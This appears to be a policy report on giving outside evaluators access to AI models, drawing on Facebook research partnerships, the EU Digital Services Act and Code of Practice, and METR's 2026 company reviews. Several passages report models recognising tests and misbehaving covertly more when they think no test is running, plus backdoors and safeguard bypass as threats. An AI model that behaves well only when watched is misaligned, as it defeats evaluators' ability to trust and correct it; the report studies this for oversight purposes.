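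This access also begins only at release, and the models with the most users are often private. Flaws tend to carry over between similar systems, so a researcher can look for an attack on an open model and then try it on a private one. But testing the private model requires an account, and the developer's terms of service may forbid the test.

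## A precedent from social media: Facebook and university researchers

Researchers who study social media depend on companies for access, much as those who study private AI models do. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, set up two formal partnerships with academics and shut down a project that ran without its permission. The European Union later gave researchers a legal right to some of the data.

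### Social Science One

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. This gave Facebook a strong reason not to share data with academics, but politicians and the public wanted independent research into its effect on elections. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to make such research possible. King had set out the idea in an academic paper only months before its launch in July, according to *Social Science One set to release massive trove of Facebook data* (2018).

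A company that shares its data usually wants to approve what researchers publish, but researchers who accept that condition are no longer independent. To avoid this, King and Persily proposed using two groups of academics. A small group of senior scholars would sign NDAs, learn what data Facebook held, and decide which data were worth studying, but they would give up the right to publish what they learned. Other academics would then apply for access, and those selected could publish without Facebook's approval. If Facebook broke its promises, the senior scholars could say so publicly. Facebook did not choose the researchers or pay them, and the money came from seven foundations.

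The data arrived much later than planned. Social Science One admitted that Facebook and the academics took longer than expected to negotiate new legal agreements and build privacy tools. In August 2019, the foundations threatened to withdraw if Facebook did not deliver by the end of September. Facebook first released a limited dataset about 32 million web links. In February 2020, 19 months after the launch, King and Persily announced the full version in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. It covered 38 million links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times, with over 10 trillion numbers summarising who had seen and shared them.

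### Noise in the data, and a mistake

Facebook protected its users with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published figures. If 1,000 people in some age group shared a link, the dataset might show 970 or 1,013. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. With an ε of 0.1, the probability can change by no more than about 11%, so an observer learns very little about whether that person is in the data.

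This protection makes the data harder to analyse. If a researcher uses the noisy number of views to predict the number of shares in a simple regression, the noise multiplies the estimated effect by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true view counts and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the effect looks half as large as it is. In more complicated analyses, noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed methods to correct for this. The methods work because researchers know how much noise Facebook added.

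Researchers did not know that the data contained a mistake until 2021, when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most viewed content and found that the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, the New York Times reported that September. These were users whose political leanings Facebook could not infer from their activity. Any study based on the data of how Americans in general shared news was therefore skewed towards politically engaged people.

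Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, but by then academics had been using the data for about a year and a half. Social Science One had protected their freedom to publish, but it could not guarantee that Facebook's figures were complete. METR is in a similar position when it relies on a developer's assurances about how a model was trained.

### The study of the 2020 election

The second partnership began in early 2020 and drew on scholars who already had links to Social Science One. Academics and Meta researchers planned 17 papers on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. Every paper had an outside academic as lead author, and the outside academics had the final say over the study's design and the interpretation of results. They registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.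 Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

Meta's staff handled the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch by screen share while Meta's researchers ran it, but they did not have users' individual data on their own computers.

The main experiments changed what consenting users saw around the election:

| Change | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
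| Newest posts first, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Less time on the platforms and more untrustworthy content; no significant effect on polarisation |
| No reshared posts, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news and less knowledge of it; no detectable effect on political opinions |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | No measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims |
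| Deactivated account, for six weeks | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram, including comparison groups | Little effect on political attitudes; slightly better mood |

The first three experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, along with an analysis of the news available to 208 million American users. That analysis found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reported that, across the studies, Meta's algorithms strongly influenced what people saw and did on the platforms, but changing them did not shift political attitudes.

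Researchers kept publishing results from the last experiment for several more years. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) estimated that deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small effect. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was the independent observer of the academics' project with Meta. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read internal emails and drafts, and conducted 41 interviews. In a commentary in *Science*, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model. He described its independence as "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons.

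Meta could reject work on privacy or legal grounds. It also limited the experiments to changes such as turning off the algorithm, and would not let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The academics could learn a lot by asking Meta's researchers questions, but former employees told Wagner that those researchers were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

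Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first, so the first headlines were fairly favourable to Facebook. The recommendation could have been innocent, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data. The academics agreed to the order. An outside evaluator of an AI model could face the same problem if the test period was short and the developer suggested which tests to run.

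Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, then said the papers added to evidence that the company's platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal, pointing out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after the academics protested. The academics had hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's, so that the company could not influence how they described their findings.

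### The dispute over the news feed

Although Wagner had watched the project closely, a further problem became prominent only in 2024. The experiments ran from late September to late December 2020. In early November, Meta introduced emergency measures to reduce misinformation around the election, including changes to the news feed. Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that these changes affected the experiment with the newest-first feed, because the comparison group was using an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made stricter. They estimated that the amount of misinformation people saw had fallen by roughly a quarter, so the study could have made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was.

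Meta replied that it had disclosed the emergency measures at the time. The researchers stood by their comparison of the newest-first feed with the algorithm Meta was actually using, but accepted that a different algorithm might have produced different results. Both replies are reasonable. The experiment was valid for those three months, but readers had taken it as evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer changes a model or its filters after the test.

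### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University (NYU) had been studying political advertising on Facebook without a partnership. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which recorded each ad they saw and Facebook's explanation for showing it. The researchers could then study how advertisers targeted people, without relying on Facebook for the data.

On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's apps and pages. It also cut off their access to its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software retrieve data (Bloomberg, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who led the research, said they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In *Facebook is obstructing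 our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* (2021), they warned that the company's hostility also threatened other researchers and journalists.

Facebook gave three reasons. It said the extension broke its rules against scraping (automated data collection) and evaded its detection systems. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports that it also objected to the extension collecting usernames and profile links. Finally, Facebook said it was complying with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which had fined it $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. WIRED's *Facebook’s Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn’t Hold Up* notes that Facebook had offered the researchers data in a form it considered safer.

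Facebook's objection about user privacy was weak. Tech Policy Press replied that the "users" who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (Vincent, 2021) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had audited the extension's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". The FTC wrote to Facebook that the agency's order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's complaint about scraping had a firmer basis in its terms of service, but the company wrote those terms and could have made an exception. The 2024 AI safe-harbour proposal asked developers to promise such exceptions in advance.

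Voluntary access then shrank further. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the act requires these companies to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or public health. It sets up two routes:

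| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 2023 | Since October 2025 |
| Examples | Posts, likes and shares | What individual users saw, results of tests of algorithms |
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | "Vetted" researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |

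Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need for their research. Vetted researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. OpenAI's published contract terms, by contrast, require evaluators to get written permission to publish.

A researcher seeking internal data can apply to the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment. The regulator where the company is based then decides. That regulator is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request.

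The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The two sides can go to mediation, and *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a company can appeal the request.

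### How Article 40 has worked

The right to public data did little at first for researchers who wanted to study X. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers (Stravato Emes, 2026, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*). X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. The German site netzpolitik.org reported in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission considered a wait of more than two months an unlawful delay and decided that eligible researchers could scrape public data without the platform's permission.

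Researchers can enforce the right themselves. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data before the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. The non-profit had lost an earlier case about the German election because the court thought it had waited too long to sue.

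In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access to data and process their applications faster. X had six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, was cautious because the public version of the plan left out important details. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

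Regulators had received 49 applications for access to internal data by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's guide, written after February 2026, reported that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a formal request.

Access also doesn't guarantee good data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the companies' research tools omitted about half of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reported that a Commission official acknowledged the problem at a conference in Paris in November and recommended comparing companies' data with other sources, such as court documents and advertising records. Giglietto had found Facebook's mistake by making this kind of comparison.

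### From user data to AI models

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI product. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The classification is an awkward fit because the act has no category for AI services, as Bruns (2026) observed in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. It is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is uncertain how far it covers conversations without a web search.

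Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, make the most direct comparison between the two fields. They argue that researchers could study how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources, just as the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. They also think the act offers a chance to examine the model's design more broadly, including its training data, because design affects the information people receive. A vetted researcher might therefore be able to request some of OpenAI's internal test results. OpenAI could object that the results contained trade secrets, but a regulator would decide.

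Several parts of these arrangements would suit AI testing before release. A regulator or a body like Social Science One could choose the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to exclude its critics. A law could guarantee the right to publish and limit the reasons for withholding a finding. Developers and evaluators could register their test plans in advance and appoint an observer like Wagner. Under King and Persily's division of labour, one group could inspect a developer's confidential material and confirm that the evaluators had received what they needed, while the evaluators remained free to publish.

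The privacy methods would be much less useful for protecting a model's weights. Facebook could add noise to counts and still publish something informative because researchers wanted to know about large groups of people, but adding enough noise to hide a model's weights would also change how the model behaved. A better precedent is the way Meta's staff ran the academics' analyses on Meta's own computers. Casper and colleagues' proposal to let testers run any procedure on a model without copying it would work similarly, though testers would need a way to check that they had the right model.

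A report on a broken AI safeguard might help someone cause harm, which a study of political ads rarely does. A law for AI would therefore need an exception for hazardous details, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applied.

The biggest difference is timing. Article 40 covers services that already have tens of millions of users, and it gives a company 15 days just to ask for changes to a request, about as long as METR had for its entire test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A right to test models before release would therefore require a regulator to vet researchers and settle the terms well in advance, so that testing could begin as soon as the developer had a suitable checkpoint.

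## The European Union's Code of Practice and how much access is enough

The European Union has rules on outside testing before release, but no such vetting system for AI models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose most capable general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) appeared on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers.

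### When outsiders must test a model

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise, so a university team can qualify, and they must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A single paid contract would probably not breach this, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might.

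The developer must complete its full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, but its staff can start using the model earlier, with only lighter tests along the way.

One exception applies if the developer can't find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The European think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that this exception should be allowed only after a four-week search. It thought a firm rule would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the field.

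The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. It must also pose no materially different danger and have no known feature that would make it riskier. The older model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. A developer can't use this exception for a model that is clearly better than its predecessors at, say, cyberattacks. But the developer makes the comparison itself, using lightweight benchmarks, and might miss a new ability that those benchmarks don't measure.

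The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules, can check such decisions. The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model. If the developer used outside evaluators, it explains how it chose them, what access they had and whether their findings influenced the release. Otherwise, it explains why it used none. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had. The report is due by the day of release, so the AI Office does not approve models in advance. It may accept the report up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version.

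The developer must include any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code therefore does not clearly override a contract like OpenAI's, which requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

### What counts as "appropriate"

The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing a risk. A developer can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so a limited form of access could qualify because developers generally accept it. The Code uses "adequate" for evaluators' access after release, but its glossary doesn't define the word.

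Appendix 3.4 is more specific. Its examples of access include a model's chain of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, and three kinds of internal data:

- logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word
- activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text
- gradients, which measure how its output would change if those numbers or its weights changed slightly

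Commentators disagree about who should get everything on this list. The Future of Life Institute applies it to outside evaluators, while Apollo Research describes it as applying to the developer's own team. The Code's reporting rules refer to Appendix 3.4 for internal teams and to Appendix 3.5 for outsiders, so a developer could argue that outsiders are not entitled to the full list.

Charnock and colleagues also apply Appendix 3.4 to outside evaluators. They say these evaluators should receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a description of its intended behaviour, training data, test questions and past results, where appropriate to the risk and the method. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

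### Promises to researchers after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting applicants, which can be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on the evaluators' prompts or the answers to them without permission.

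The Code also contains a safe harbour much like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators in retaliation for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

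OpenAI's published contract terms have no such deadline. However, the promise seems to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted. A researcher with an ordinary account, like the artist Midjourney suspended, might have no protection. The promise also applies only after release, so it gives evaluators no right to publish before the public starts using a model.

### Signatories and enforcement

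The Code is voluntary, as its drafters note in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere, according to the Commission's page as quoted by the website ai-for-less-suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show compliance in another way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

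According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can now demand information from developers, require access to their models and order recalls. Outsiders might not learn how it uses these powers in a particular case, because the AI Office must protect developers' confidential business information.

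During the year without enforcement, some evaluators got fewer than 20 business days for their evaluations, including Apollo for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's evaluators for GPT-5.5. Neither case was necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are a guideline for most evaluations, not a fixed minimum. But the Commission can now ask a developer to justify a shorter period.

### Three proposed levels of access

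Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) in January 2026 to make "appropriate" more concrete. They interpret the levels as matching the Code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They expect the levels to change as practice develops. In the table, each level includes everything in the one before, and the example tests follow from the access listed.

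| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, full control of fine-tuning, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design of safeguards, assurances about internal tests | Tool configurations, run settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
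| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| A test it permits | Ask a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack | Fine-tune the model to bring out a hidden ability | Suppress the model's recognition of a test and see whether it behaves worse |
| A test it rules out | Fine-tune the model to bring out a hidden ability | Look for signs of deception in the model's activations | Search records of staff using the model for misbehaviour |

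Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities. They would consider AL3 if a release decision depended on the results. A developer could also mix levels, for instance giving deep access to the model but little information about its training.

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today, citing developers that have at various times offered fine-tuning, word probabilities or control over word choice. But these were separate features, and no developer that answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys reported giving evaluators an interface for fine-tuning. AL2 is technically feasible but not yet normal practice before release.

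The proposal is inconsistent about time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests, yet set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. They also warn that time and access are not interchangeable. An evaluator with one week would struggle to read a large set of internal reports, and months of black-box testing might still miss a problem visible in the activations.

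A common scale also works only if everyone uses it the same way. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. But they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. If a developer reported "AL1 access", readers would not know whether the evaluators had read the model's reasoning.

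### What a clean test can prove

An evaluator who runs a test many times without seeing a failure has not shown that failures never happen. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

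(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, after 300 trials without a failure. At that rate, a million uses of the model would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

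Time and request limits therefore affect what an evaluator can prove. Suppose each trial takes the model four hours and the developer allows ten at once. The evaluator can finish 300 trials in five days, but 3,000 would take 50 days, longer than 20 business days. An evaluator with one week could not show that the failure rate was below 0.1%, even if the model never failed.

Deeper access can make some of these measurements much faster. If a model gives a certain forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester would need 10,000 attempts on average to see it. A tester who can read the probability of each word in the answer can multiply those probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer. This works only for an answer the tester has specified in advance, but Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities generally allow significant results with fewer samples.

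The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios provide much less evidence than 300 different scenarios, because a model that handles one wording of a scenario safely will probably handle the others safely.

### Why more trials may not help

Running more trials makes a result more precise, but it doesn't correct for weak prompts or poor software, which can make a model seem less capable than it is. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much lower with OpenAI's coding software than with METR's own, and repeating the test with OpenAI's software would not have revealed the difference. Getting a model to show its full abilities is called elicitation, and the Code requires developers to leave a safety margin in case their elicitation was poor.

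A model that recognises a test creates a different problem. Suppose it recognises a share a of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials reveal how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use becomes:

3 / (n × (1 − a))

GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising Apollo's sandbagging test in 52% of trials. If a model recognised that share of 300 clean trials, the bound would be 3/144, or about 2%, instead of 1%. If it recognised every trial, the formula would give no bound, however many trials the evaluator ran. In practice, the evaluator also doesn't know how many of the trials the model recognised, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

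### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box tests. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they try. Black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. A backdoor might respond only to one phrase, and testers who never typed it would see nothing wrong. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks.

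Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, updates this argument for models that recognise tests. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but it supports its case with experiments. In one, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. The experiment required changing the model's reasoning partway through, which an evaluator with standard black-box access could not have done.

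Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while an analysis of its activations found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5%. Another Anthropic method, which translates a model's internal activity into text, found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had not mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour became more common.

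Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, a version with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations. If a developer can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Apollo would also require a developer to give outside evaluators the equivalent of whatever its own testers used, unless it can show that the evaluators don't need it. A regulator could apply this rule without first defining "adequate" access, which makes it attractive. But it would reward developers that run only shallow tests themselves.

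White-box methods are new and can mislead. Researchers analysing activations might mistake some other internal pattern for a sign that the model recognises a test. Suppressing a pattern could also affect the model in unintended ways, so if the model then behaves worse, that does not prove it had behaved well only because it recognised the test. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own reports, and outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the activations.

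Evaluators can answer some questions without white-box access. They can test safeguards on the finished product, and they can use fine-tuning to check whether a criminal could remove those safeguards from a model with downloadable weights. Access to activations matters most for checking claims that a model has no hidden aims, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of that.

### The security case against it

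Hurel and colleagues examined what could go wrong when outsiders get access. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and held three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. They identified seven threats:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
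- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone finds a way around the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after the test, and someone exploits it.

Any of these could lead to weaponisation, where someone uses the model to cause harm. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each threat and for weaponisation. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table lists the high ratings.

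| Kind of access | High risk of |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Safety bypass |
| Reading weights and activations | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights and activations, including fine-tuning | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
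| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluators. In the example closest to outside evaluation, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Other examples include thefts of business data through a chatbot's stolen login tokens and a former Google employee accused of taking trade secrets. The examples show that such attacks happen, but not how often an evaluator would be the cause.

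The matrix also doesn't measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Customers can already prompt a public model, so an evaluator with the same access adds little risk of a safety bypass. The added risk is greater with a helpful-only or unreleased model, which customers can't use. The matrix has no column for what the test might reveal, which a developer would also have to weigh against the risk when deciding whether access is worthwhile.

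Fine-tuning is the hardest case. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks, but it falls in the matrix row that Hurel and colleagues consider the most dangerous. They disagree less than it seems, because Hurel and colleagues recommend that the evaluator fine-tune an isolated copy through the developer's interface, which leaves the public model unchanged and the weights with the developer. The main remaining danger is that someone steals the evaluator's login and uses the altered copy. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting the copy after the test.

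### Ways to give access more securely

**On-site rooms** are the simplest option. Evaluators read documents or run experiments in the developer's building, on computers that can't send files out. Other industries already use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. The setup makes large-scale copying difficult, although evaluators will still remember what they learned. It is less practical for a small university group, which would have to send staff to the developer's offices for weeks. Evaluators may also have to put private test questions on the developer's computers, where the developer could see them.

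A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The developer loads the model into it, the evaluator loads the test, and both receive only the agreed results. In theory, this keeps both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. An attacker might also work out secrets from side effects such as how long a computation takes, a risk that Hurel and colleagues note for computing infrastructure. Enclaves may be practical for short, fixed tests before they can support weeks of open-ended research.

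**Remote queries** let an evaluator examine a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The evaluator might request the activations at one point in the model, or suppress a pattern and see the new answer. This would support much of the work Apollo wants to do, and evaluators could work from their own offices. But the answers can reveal secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model from the word probabilities it returned, and activations and gradients reveal more. The developer can limit the number of queries and review them for signs of copying, but strict limits would prevent some legitimate experiments, and the reviews would show the developer what the evaluator was testing.

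**Vetting** addresses the separate risk that an evaluator is dishonest or careless. Hurel and colleagues suggest screening staff and checking an organisation's security before giving it access. Vetting would not stop an honest evaluator from making a mistake or losing a password, so they also recommend hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically. These measures are cheap and work at every level of access.

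Vetting could also exclude small organisations that can't afford the necessary security, and a developer that did the vetting itself could use it to keep out critics. interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators instead. A university team could then pass one check and use it with several developers.

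## Reviews of unreleased models and of an incident: METR in 2026

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before the full risk assessment that the European Code of Practice requires. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI's risks. In 2026, it tried some alternatives, reviewing unreleased models at four companies, helping to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, and studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

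### What a test at launch leaves out

Inside an AI company, a model often works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. It may have many of the same permissions as the employee who started it. The harm it could do depends partly on those permissions and on how closely the company monitors it, and testing the model alone can't measure either.

In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says that developers could once have argued that agents were too unreliable to get far without human help, but that this argument has become weaker. He also notes that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once developers start selling them to the public. A developer could therefore rely heavily on a much more powerful model internally while disclosing little about it.

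METR decided to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of single models at launch. In late 2025, it announced that it wanted to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that the AI industry will lose control of its systems.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The first assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

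Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about non-public matters, such as what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public evidence METR could use, and METR wrote a single public report on all four companies.

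The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

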